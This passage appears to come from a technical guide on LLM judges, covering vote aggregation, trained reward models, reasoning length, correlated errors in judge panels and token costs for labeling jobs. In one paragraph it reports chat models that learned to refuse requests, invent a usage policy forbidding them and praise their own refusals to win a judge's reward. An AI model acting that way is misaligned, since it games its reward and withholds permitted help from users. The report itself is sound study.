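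Training can also change which criteria a judge applies. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained Llama judge preferred the longer list for its detail, while a trained version of the same model preferred the response that named exactly two. If a judge applies different sensible criteria in different votes, it is less likely to make the same oversight in all of them.

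More votes help only if the verdict depends on the rationale. A judge that favors a response from the start and then justifies it will give the same verdict however many rationales it writes. Some training methods may encourage this by showing a model the right answer and asking for a rationale that leads to it. Mahan and colleagues found that a judge trained on such rationales did well on comparisons like those in its training data but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench.

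Training can also reduce the gain from voting, because a judge rewarded for each correct verdict may learn to give the same verdict each time it judges the same case.

### DeepSeek-GRM

The most detailed test of voting with a trained judge comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM to write its own criteria, which they call principles, for each comparison. The model then critiques the responses based on those principles and scores each one from 1 to 10.

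An early experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On a hard set of chat comparisons, GPT-4o was 76.1 percent accurate without principles and 75.9 percent accurate with principles it had written itself. Using only the principles that had led to correct scores raised accuracy to 77.8 percent. Selecting them required knowing the correct answers, so a judge would have to learn to write good principles without those answers.

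Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, in two stages. First, they had a larger DeepSeek model judge each training example three times, and trained Gemma on the correct judgments, leaving out examples that DeepSeek got right all three times. In the second stage, Gemma wrote its own judgments and received a reward of 1 if it scored the best response above all the others and −1 otherwise, including when there was a tie for the highest score.

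DeepSeek-GRM votes by judging the same comparison several times at a temperature of 0.5, with the responses shuffled each time, and a program adds up each response's scores. With 32 votes, the totals can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rarer. The table shows each judge's average score across RewardBench, RMB (a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness) and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE contains human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena, and the other contains responses with checkable answers. All the judges use Gemma 2 27B.

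| Judge | Greedy run | 1 vote | 8 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with a filter | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM after the first stage only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| Judge that names a winner without scores | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| CLoud, with a separate scoring model | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |

Without the filter, 32 votes score 3.1 points higher than one random vote but only 1.1 higher than the greedy run. Some of that 1.1 may come from shuffling the responses, since a single greedy run uses only one order. Most of the gain over one vote comes from the first seven additional votes, which add about 0.4 points each, while the next 24 add less than 0.02 each.

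The second training stage made voting more useful. Eight votes had beaten a single vote by 1.5 points, and after this stage they beat it by 2.7, even though a single vote was hardly more accurate than before. But greedy decoding improved too, so the gain from eight votes over greedy decoding rose only from 0.5 to 0.7 points.

The principles explain little of voting's benefit over greedy decoding. A version of DeepSeek-GRM without them scored 67.5 with greedy decoding and 68.0 with eight votes. Adding principles raised both scores by about 2.5 points, so the gain from voting stayed nearly the same.

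The CLoud judge gained only 0.3 points from using eight votes instead of one. It writes a critique, and a separate model reads the critique and outputs a score. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the scores, which varied little even when the critiques changed a lot.

### Filtering out weak rationales

The filter is a second model, also based on Gemma 2 27B, that rates how likely each rationale is to be right. Liu and colleagues trained it on rationales labeled by whether their scores identified the best response. By default, the filter discards the lower-rated half of the votes before the program adds up the scores.

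Suppose four votes give response 1 scores of 8, 7, 4 and 5, and response 2 scores of 6, 6, 9 and 8. Response 2 wins 29 to 24. If the filter gives the last two rationales the lowest ratings, only the first two votes count, and response 1 wins 15 to 12.

With 32 votes, the filter raised the average score from 71.0 to 72.8. Filtering eight votes gave a score of 72.0, which was still higher than 32 votes without the filter. Keeping the best eight of 32 votes was about as good as keeping 16, but keeping only one reduced the score to 71.5.

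The filter may work partly by adding a second opinion about the responses, rather than by finding flaws in the reasoning. When it kept only one vote, accuracy on PPE's checkable answers rose from 60.4 to 65.2 percent, while accuracy on RMB fell from 69.7 to 65.2. A scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same Gemma model has similar strengths and weaknesses, scoring 66.7 percent on the checkable answers and 57.9 on RMB. Adding the scalar model's preference directly to an unfiltered vote could test this explanation. If that worked as well as the filter, a labeling job could score each response once with the scalar model instead of running a second model on every rationale.

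The filter needs labeled comparisons, as do the fitted rules for combining vote counts. It needs many more than the rules do because it has to learn to read rationales, while the rules have only three numbers to fit.

### Voting compared with a much larger model

Liu and colleagues also tested whether voting could replace a larger judge. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0 percent with greedy decoding, 88.5 with 32 votes and 89.8 with eight filtered votes. A judge based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 88.4 percent with greedy decoding.

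The larger judge had much less training for the task. Liu and colleagues gave it 50,000 example judgments and skipped the second stage of training because of limited computing resources. That stage raised the 27-billion-parameter judge's greedy score by 1.5 points. The same improvement would put the larger judge at 89.9 percent, ahead of the smaller judge with 32 unfiltered votes.

The smaller judge doesn't necessarily need less computation than DeepSeek-V3. Using 27 billion parameters 32 times takes more processing per token than using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters once would, and DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of them for each token. The smaller judge's practical advantage is that it fits on less hardware.

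### What voting added in 2024

Two papers from 2024 had already combined trained judges with voting. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma models to check a math solution step by step and then answer whether it is correct. The final score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 rationales. On grade-school problems, averaging just two rationales beat using a single greedy one for all three model sizes.

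The best-known result is that Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on these problems rose from 73 to 93.4 percent when a trained verifier picked the best of several solutions. That gain came from generating more solutions, training the verifier and voting combined. Results on college mathematics give a rough upper limit on voting's share. Accuracy there was 47.6 percent with one solution, 53.0 percent when a conventional verifier picked from 32, and 56.1 percent with the generative verifier and 32 votes. The generative verifier could beat the conventional one with a single rationale, so voting probably contributed less than 3.1 points of the 8.5-point gain.

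Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge preferences. They sampled rationales, paired those that led to right verdicts with those that led to wrong ones, and trained the judge to favor the former. They measured the effect of voting separately. For a judge trained on general chat, 32 votes added 1.6 points on comparisons similar to its training data and 3.8 on RewardBench. For a judge trained on math, code and logic, the gains were 4.6 and 4.9 points.

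On the chat comparisons, training mattered much more than voting. The trained judge scored 73.9 percent with 32 votes, so it would have scored about 72.3 with one. The untrained judge reached only 67.8 percent with 32. On RewardBench, the trained judge's lead depended more on voting. It scored 81.9 percent, compared with 77.8 for the untrained judge, and nearly all of that lead would disappear if the trained judge had only one vote. (The paper also gives a lower figure for the untrained judge, 75.2 percent, which would leave a lead of about three points.)

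### J1 and the effect of ties

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 artificial comparisons, each with one deliberately worse response. The judges learned to reason for about 500 tokens before naming a winner. Compared with greedy decoding, voting over 32 judgments sampled at a temperature of 1 raised accuracy across both parts of PPE from 59.8 to 61.3 percent for the smaller judge and from 69.6 to 70.4 percent for the larger one.

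The gains on human preferences were smaller than this average for both judges. Accuracy on the Chatbot Arena comparisons rose from 60.3 to 60.6 percent for the smaller judge and from 66.3 to 67.0 for the larger one. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy there rose similarly, from 64.7 percent with greedy decoding to 65.3 with 32 votes. These comparisons are the closest to a preference labeling job. If voting changes 10 percent of the roughly 10,200 labels, the standard error of the gain is about 0.3 points, so the smaller J1 judge's 0.3-point gain could easily be chance.

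Whitehouse and colleagues also trained versions of J1 that score one response at a time from 0 to 10. Voting seemed to help these judges far more. Averaging 32 scores for each response raised the larger judge's accuracy from 57.8 to 70.0 percent.

Much of that gain comes from breaking ties, which count as errors in this test. On the checkable answers, the larger judge's greedy scores were right 65.0 percent of the time and tied 13.7 percent of the time. Breaking those ties at random would raise accuracy to about 71.9 percent. The average of 32 scores reached 74.8 percent, a gain of about 2.9 points over random tie-breaking, compared with 9.8 over the greedy scores. Scoring each response 32 times takes 64 runs per comparison, and the result is only 0.4 points better than one greedy run of the J1 judge that compares both responses together.

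### Whether long reasoning leaves less for voting to gain

A judge that reasons at length can check its own work within one rationale, so it might gain less from additional ones. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained such judges from models that already reasoned at length. They rewarded the models only for correct verdicts and showed them no example rationales. The trained judges often reconsider earlier steps and compare the responses from several angles before choosing one.

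On RewardBench, 16 votes raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 82.2 to 84.8 percent, but raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.9 percent. On PandaLM, where people chose the better response, the smaller judge gained 3.0 points and the larger gained 1.4. The larger judge's RewardBench result suggests that long reasoning leaves less to gain from voting. Voting removed 8 percent of that judge's errors, whereas eight votes removed 17 percent of DeepSeek-GRM's errors compared with a single random vote.

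Results on PPE show the opposite. The table averages results across three subjects on which all of these judges were tested: general knowledge, competition math and graduate-level science. The single runs of DeepSeek-GRM and J1 used greedy decoding.

| Judge | Single run | With voting | Votes | Gain in points | Gain per added vote | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 63.1% | 63.6% | 32 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 2% |
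| J1 8B | 62.9% | 66.6% | 32 | 3.7 | 0.12 | 10% |
| J1 70B | 77.0% | 78.2% | 32 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B | 70.8% | 72.4% | 5 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 5% |
| Reward Reasoning Model 32B | 80.7% | 81.7% | 5 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 5% |

Here, the judges with long reasoning gained more from five votes than DeepSeek-GRM did from 32. The gain per added vote overstates their advantage, because the first few votes usually help most. Their rationales are also longer, so each vote takes more compute. Guo and colleagues don't specify in their main results whether the single runs used greedy decoding or random sampling, so the gains they report may not be comparable with the others.

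The smaller judge gained more points than the larger one in both families, probably because it had more errors to correct. The effect of reasoning length is harder to isolate, since the judges also differ in their base models and training data. A clean test would vary one judge's reasoning length and measure the gain from voting at each length.

It's also uncertain how well these gains carry over to the best current judges. J1 70B was right in both orders on only 60.0 percent of JudgeBench comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6 percent on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' test, so it had far fewer errors for voting to correct.

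### Using agreement to train the judge

Votes can also serve as training data, so that the judge improves without extra votes on every comparison it labels later. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 judges vote eight times on each training comparison and rewarded the verdicts that matched a combined label, based on the current votes and the labels the comparison received earlier in training.

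Suppose a vote for the first response counts as 1 and a vote for the second as −1. If five of eight votes favor the first response, the current average is 0.25. If the earlier labels average −0.5, the two averages sum to −0.25, so the new label favors the second response. If the sum is zero, neither verdict earns a reward. Among the rationales that reach the chosen verdict, those most similar in meaning to the others earn a small bonus.

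Training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5, with the trained judge using greedy decoding. Training on human labels instead gave 72.5, and training on a plain majority vote gave 71.7. The method still used human labels to select its training data. Liang and colleagues removed comparisons on which all eight of the judge's votes matched the human label, leaving those the judge could still learn from.

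Rewarding agreement can reinforce errors, because a judge that is usually wrong about a comparison earns rewards for repeating the mistake. The earlier labels seem to limit this problem by making the training target more stable. Without them, the judge scored 70.4, slightly worse than before training.

Voting still helped the ConsistRM judge, which was trained to agree with itself, although such training might be expected to remove the benefit of voting. Liang and colleagues compared 1 to 16 votes at a high temperature with the 4-billion-parameter model. The untrained judge's gains were unstable, and the judge trained on human labels improved only a little. The ConsistRM judge kept improving with more votes and eventually matched an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains are measured against a single sampled vote, not a greedy run.

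## Another vote, a longer rationale or a different judge

A developer who can spend three times as much on each comparison could collect three votes from the same judge, ask for a longer rationale, add votes from two other models, or use one vote from a larger model. Few experiments compare these options at equal cost, and the best choice depends on why the judge makes mistakes.

### Three votes or one longer rationale

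Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared voting and reasoning directly. They ran small Qwen3 models on RewardBench and showed each pair of responses in both orders. These models have built-in reasoning that can be turned on or off, so the same model could judge with and without it. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy and its computation relative to a single run without reasoning. The rubric is a written checklist for the type of task.

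| Method | Computation | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, reasoning off | 1.0 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Combined votes, reasoning off | 3.0 | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| One run with a rubric, reasoning off | 1.2–1.3 | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| One run, reasoning on | 1.5–2.5 | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Averaged over the four categories, voting added 0.9 points for three times the computation, while reasoning added 10.5 points for 1.8 times.

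Reasoning would look more expensive in money than the computation figures suggest. Those figures count a token the judge reads about the same as one it writes, but providers charge several times more for written tokens. One long rationale might therefore cost more than three short votes. Still, the votes gained so little that buying a few more would hardly have closed a gap of nearly ten points.

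On safety, the rubric worked better than reasoning and cost less. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, safety accuracy stayed at about 72 percent with reasoning but rose to 84.5 percent with the rubric. Whether a refusal is the better response depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out an unstated policy by reasoning longer.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, also switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 judges and tested them on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The gains from reasoning were largest in math and coding, and small or sometimes negative on safety and knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude from individual cases that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something step by step, adds nothing when the better response is obvious, and can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

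*SLMJury* seems to contradict this. It tested small judges with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens, and several of the best ones did better with 10. Phi-4 scored 89.6 percent with the short limit and 87.2 with the long one, and Qwen3 14B scored 89.5 and 87.9. On math, the short limit was better for 8 of the 13 judges that could use both.

The difference probably comes from the task. The *SLMJury* prompts contained the correct answer, so on a math problem the judge only had to check whether two final answers matched. A judge that compares two solutions without an answer key has to find the error itself. Even with the answer supplied, 8 of the 13 judges did better with reasoning on general tasks. Qwen3 4B rose from 71.4 to 94.6 percent on a set of questions about which noun a pronoun refers to.

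Giving more reasoning tokens to a judge that already reasons may not improve its agreement with humans. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had models grade proofs of olympiad problems, with a reference solution in the prompt. At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 84.0 percent of 200 proofs. At its high setting, it used about 10,400 tokens per proof and again agreed on 84.0 percent. Ten decisions changed, but the gains and losses canceled out. The cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

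GPT-OSS-120B did benefit from more reasoning. On a different sample of 200 proofs, its agreement rose from 72 percent at minimal effort to 84 percent at the highest setting. Grayzel's counts imply that failing every proof would have scored about 69 percent on that sample, so at minimal effort the model was barely useful as a judge. Gemini's default setting already included a good deal of reasoning, so its result doesn't show how Gemini would do with very little.

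Islam and Song (2026), in *PLAYLISTEVAL*, found that one model judged better with low reasoning than with minimal reasoning, but high reasoning added little. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite compared answers to questions about 100-hour video collections, using video frames and audio selected by a search program. It scored 51.7 percent with minimal reasoning, close to guessing, and 59.2 percent with low reasoning. High reasoning used nearly twice as many output tokens as low reasoning but scored only 59.7 percent.

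Islam and Song then examined 100 comparisons that the four strongest judges had all misjudged. In about 61 of them, the search never found the deciding evidence, and in another 15 or so, the selected frames missed the right moment. More reasoning or voting can't make up for evidence that the judge never received.

Agreement with existing labels may not capture everything that reasoning contributes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. After this training, judges with and without reasoning differed much less in how well they matched its scores. But when the researchers used the judges to train chat models, GPT-OSS-120B rated a model trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge far higher than one trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. More reasoning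 effort improved the ratings further.

However, those ratings are poor evidence that the responses were better. The highly rated chat models had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade the requests, and declare the refusal appropriate, and GPT-OSS-120B rewarded them for it.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of different models might seem to avoid the main weakness of repeated votes from one judge, which tend to contain the same error. How far it does so depends on r, the correlation between two judges' errors. If n judges are equally accurate, the average of their errors varies 1 + (n − 1)r times as much as it would if they erred independently. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent judges that would provide an equally steady average:

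effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges can never raise that number above 1/r, which is about 4.8 here.

The same formula applies to repeated votes. The MiniMax judges that Yang and colleagues sampled had a correlation of about 0.7 between votes on the same comparison, so three votes from one of them provide as much information as 1.25 independent votes. Three different judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide as much as 1.7. A different judge usually adds more information than another vote from the same judge, but much less than an independent vote would.

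Both of these values of r for different judges were measured. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items from each of four datasets. On MNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, r was 0.39. This made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and five of them equivalent to 2.0. Judges from different companies were nearly as correlated as judges from the same one. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

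Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation of 0.21 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their ten judges were five small open models, each with two prompts, tested on 1,133 comparisons from RewardBench 2.

Both papers use the formula above. They also calculate a second measure from the eigenvalues of the full correlation table, which allows some pairs of judges to be more alike than others. For Kohli's panel on MNLI, the two measures were almost equal, at 2.18 and 2.16. Hossain and colleagues caution that effective votes don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, as their results for different panels on 400 of the RewardBench 2 comparisons illustrate.

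| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | r | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Small open models, one prompt each | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six large models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

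The three judges with the fewest effective votes were the most accurate panel. Adding weak judges made errors more varied but also much more common. The ten-judge result understates that panel's accuracy, because 13 percent of comparisons ended in a tie and counted as errors. On a safety dataset where the large models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3 percent, about the same as the 71 percent that GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok averaged individually.

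The high correlation among accurate judges may partly reflect faulty labels. Suppose each judge disagrees with the labels on 8 percent of comparisons, and the label is wrong in half of those cases. All the judges share those apparent errors, so r would be about 0.48 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random hardly changed r for their ten small judges. But those judges disagreed with 37 percent of the labels, so faulty labels would account for a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

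### A panel or its best member

Kohli's results compare a majority of nine with the best judge on each dataset. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, and the task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
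| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three of the four datasets. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labeled items changed the result by at most 0.2 points. Even on the 319 MNLI items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more similar. On MNLI, r rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. So a developer can't assume that the gains from longer rationales and from more judges will add up.

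The best single judge is a hard baseline to beat, because Kohli identified it from the same labels used for the test. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5 percent, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would be on average. A panel can protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best from choosing a weak one.

Grayzel's proof-grading data can be used to compare such a panel with repeated votes by one model. In three reruns on 200 proofs, the majority of a model's own three runs scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than its average run. A majority of three different models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B) averaged 88.0 percent, 3.2 points above the average of its members. But DeepSeek alone averaged 88.8 percent, and 90.1 percent with three votes.

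A developer could easily have chosen the wrong model, though. GPT-OSS had led in the original run on those 200 proofs, but on another benchmark of 435 proofs, Gemma had the highest Cohen's κ of the three models and DeepSeek the lowest. The majority vote's κ was within 0.01 of the best model's on the full set of 1,000 proofs, and 0.02 higher than the best model's on the 435-proof benchmark.

### Errors that nearly every judge makes

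Even a judge that works very differently can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two direct labelers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. They collected 84 of Jev's most confident errors on rating scales. Three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts on these cases, when 50.3 percent would be expected if the errors were independent. The figure was 97.2 percent with more reasoning and 94.8 percent with higher-priced models from the same companies. The models also repeated 86.5 percent of the Decider's most confident errors.

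Many of these cases may not be plain mistakes. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 cases Jev got wrong, and they disagreed on 62 of those. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, though they didn't test this. If they are right, clearer instructions could correct errors that a panel or a more expensive judge would not.

A panel that took the median verdict was never significantly better than the best single judge in their tests. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

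### One large judge or many votes from a small one

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) provides the closest match in cost. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 gave scores from 1 to 10 to four responses for each of 1,753 prompts, with a short explanation but no built-in reasoning. The response with the highest average score won. In some runs, Lail added one sentence to the judge's prompt about what matters in that type of task, such as whether the mathematical steps are correct.

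| Judge | Votes | Added sentence | Accuracy | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | $0.013 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | $0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2% | $0.015 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | $0.016 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | $0.066 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | $0.070 |

Eight votes from the mini model cost slightly more than one GPT-5.4 vote and were 7.5 points more accurate. Part of this advantage comes from pricing, because the provider charged for the prompt only once when it returned eight answers. If it had charged for the prompt with every vote, about four mini votes would have cost as much as one GPT-5.4 vote. Four mini votes were 76.8 percent accurate, still 5 points ahead of one GPT-5.4 vote.

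Ties are a bigger problem for the comparison. A single GPT-5.4 vote left 353 ties for first place, about 20 percent of the prompts, and Lail counted them all as errors. Eight votes left only 77. If every tie was between the right response and one other, breaking ties at random would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy to 81.9 percent with one vote and 83.7 with eight. The gain from voting would then be 1.8 points instead of 9.8, and one GPT-5.4 vote could match eight mini votes. This assumption favors the single vote as much as possible, and the true gain lies between those two figures. A judge that picks the better of two responses has far fewer ties to break, so the small model's advantage may not carry over to that kind of labeling.

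More votes from the mini model also wouldn't reproduce the larger model's labels. With eight votes each, the two models chose the same winner for 79 percent of prompts, and this share had almost stopped rising as votes were added.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a study of judges that check the work of computer-use agents, reports that a smaller model with more reasoning often beats a larger one with less, at a lower cost. Lail ran the test with reasoning switched off, so it can't show whether eight short mini votes would beat one mini vote with a long rationale.

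In Grayzel's test, the cheap judge nearly matched the expensive one without extra votes. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1 percent agreement over four runs at $0.0016 per proof, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5 percent in its only run at $0.162 per proof. The reference solution probably helped the cheaper model more. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without a reference were about 10 percent less accurate than the leading models.

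In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), panels of five small models cost $0.0019 per criterion, 97 percent less than the $0.064 for panels of five leading models. But their decisions differed too often for the small models to replace the leading ones.

### Testing the options on a calibration set

A developer can compare the options by checking which comparisons a candidate judge gets right, as well as its overall accuracy. Suppose the current judge is usually wrong on 40 of 200 labeled comparisons. Replacing it with a candidate that gets 30 of those 40 right and 10 of the other 160 wrong would raise accuracy by 10 points. A candidate that makes the same 10 new errors but gets only 8 of the 40 right would lower accuracy by one point. The table lists what each option can correct and the result that would justify its cost.

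| Extra spending | What it can correct | Sign in the calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| More votes from the same judge | Errors on comparisons it usually gets right | The majority of about 20 votes is clearly more accurate than a single vote |
| A longer rationale | Missed steps in math, code or other checkable work | Accuracy rises at the next reasoning setting, and verdicts don't merely change |
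| A clearer instruction or a reference answer | Errors from unstated rules or missing facts | Different judges give the same wrong verdict, and people can name the rule or fact behind the label |
| Votes from different judges | Errors specific to one model | The judges are about equally accurate and seldom wrong on the same comparisons |
| A stronger judge | Errors the current judge repeats in most votes | It is right on many of those comparisons and makes few new errors |

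## The token bill and waiting time for millions of comparisons

Most providers charge by the token, and they charge more for text the judge writes than for text it reads. The bill for a labeling job depends on the length of the comparisons and rationales, the number of votes, and whether the provider charges full price each time the judge rereads the same prompt. The waiting time depends mostly on how much the judge writes.

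### Three kinds of tokens

The cost of labeling one comparison, in dollars, is

cost = (F · p_F + R · p_R + G · p_G) / 1,000,000

F is the number of input tokens the judge reads for the first time, R is the number it reuses from an earlier request, and G is the number it generates. Each p is the price per million tokens of that kind. OpenAI uses the same three terms to calculate charges for its business customers. G includes the rationale, the verdict and any built-in reasoning. Google, for example, charges the output price for "thinking tokens".

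Generated tokens cost more than prompt tokens because the model has to produce them one at a time. It can process a whole prompt at once, but each token of an answer depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the processor has to load the model's weights from memory again. Servers spread this work across many requests by generating their answers together, but generating a token still takes more machine time than reading one. Many current models cost five times as much per output token as per input token.

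Reused input is cheap because the server can keep its intermediate results for a prompt, a technique called *prompt caching*. The results for each token depend on all the text before it, so reuse stops at the first difference between two prompts. Votes that show the responses in the same order can share the whole prompt, but votes in opposite orders can share only the part before the first response. Putting the instructions and the user's request at the start lets votes in either order reuse them.

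### The bill for a million comparisons

Suppose a job has a million comparisons of 2,000 input tokens each. The judge votes eight times per comparison, four times in each order, and writes 400 tokens per vote. It generates 3.2 billion tokens, whereas a one-token verdict in each order would take 2 million. If the judge rereads the prompt for every vote, it reads 16 billion tokens. If it reads the prompt once in each order and saves the results, it reads 4 billion tokens and reuses the saved results for the other 12 billion.

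This table lists prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of November 13, 2026. The second price column is for prompts the server saves for five minutes, which costs 25 percent more than reading them without saving.

| Model | Input | Input saved for reuse | Reused input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (strong) | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middling) | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
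| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Anthropic also halves all these prices for batch jobs, which don't return results immediately. The next table applies the prices to the whole job.

| Setup | Fable 5.2 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict in each order, batch | $16,040 | $4,010 | $201 |
| 8 votes, 400 tokens each, no discounts | $256,000 | $64,000 | $3,200 |
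| The same with caching | $170,400 | $43,200 | $2,220 |
| The same in a batch | $128,000 | $32,000 | $1,600 |
| The same with both | $85,200 | $21,600 | $1,110 |
| 8 votes, 2,400 tokens each, no discounts | $896,000 | $224,000 | $11,200 |
| The same with both discounts | $405,200 | $101,600 | $5,110 |

For the 400-token rationales, the two discounts together cut the bill to about a third. The eight votes then cost 8.5 cents per comparison with Fable, 2.2 cents with Sonnet and about a tenth of a cent with Haiku. Lambert's figure of less than one cent for an AI label is therefore realistic for a small model, or for a mid-tier model that gives only a verdict, but not for eight votes with rationales from a strong judge.

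After the first vote in each order, further votes are cheaper because the judge has already processed the prompt. With both discounts, adding one vote to each of the million comparisons costs $8,200 with Fable, $2,100 with Sonnet and $110 with Haiku.

Caching saves little when the rationales are long. At 2,400 tokens each, roughly what Gemini 3.1 Pro used per proof at its default setting in Grayzel's test, the judge writes 19.2 billion tokens. Output then accounts for about 86 percent of Fable's bill before caching, so caching alone saves less than 10 percent.

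The price gap between small and larger models is also wider here than in the experiments on voting. Lail compared GPT-5.4 with its mini version, and the larger model costs about 3.3 times as much per token at the September 2026 rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*. Sonnet costs 20 times as much as Haiku, and Fable costs 80 times as much. Eight Haiku votes with 2,400-token rationales cost about a third as much as a bare verdict from Fable in each order, though these prices don't show whether Haiku's labels would be good enough.

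### When the discounts don't apply

The calculation with both discounts assumes that every vote after the first reuses the saved prompt. In a batch job, the provider decides when each request runs, and two votes on the same comparison may run more than five minutes apart. The buyer then pays to save the prompt again. If this happened to every vote, Fable's batch bill would be $144,000, or $16,000 more than without caching. Caching saves money on Fable if the judge reuses more than about 20 percent of its input tokens, and in this job it can reuse at most 75 percent.

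Anthropic will also save a prompt for an hour at twice the normal input price. That would bring Fable's batch bill to $97,200 if every later vote used the saved prompt. Google charges by the hour for storage, plus a reduced price for reused input. Providers also set minimum lengths for cached prompts, so a developer should check that 2,000 tokens are enough for the chosen model.

Some providers can return several answers to one request and charge for the prompt only once, as in Lail's test. The input bill for this job would then cover 4 billion tokens at the normal rate, with no charge for reuse.

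Reusing the instructions that are identical for every comparison can reduce the bill a little further. If they make up 500 of the 2,000 tokens, the new input falls from 4 billion tokens to about 3 billion, which saves about $4,900 on Fable's bill with both discounts. The saving could be larger for short comparisons. Lee and colleagues' prompt averaged 830 tokens, but the post and its two summaries averaged only 304 words, so roughly half of the prompt was instructions.

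### The same price per token doesn't mean the same bill

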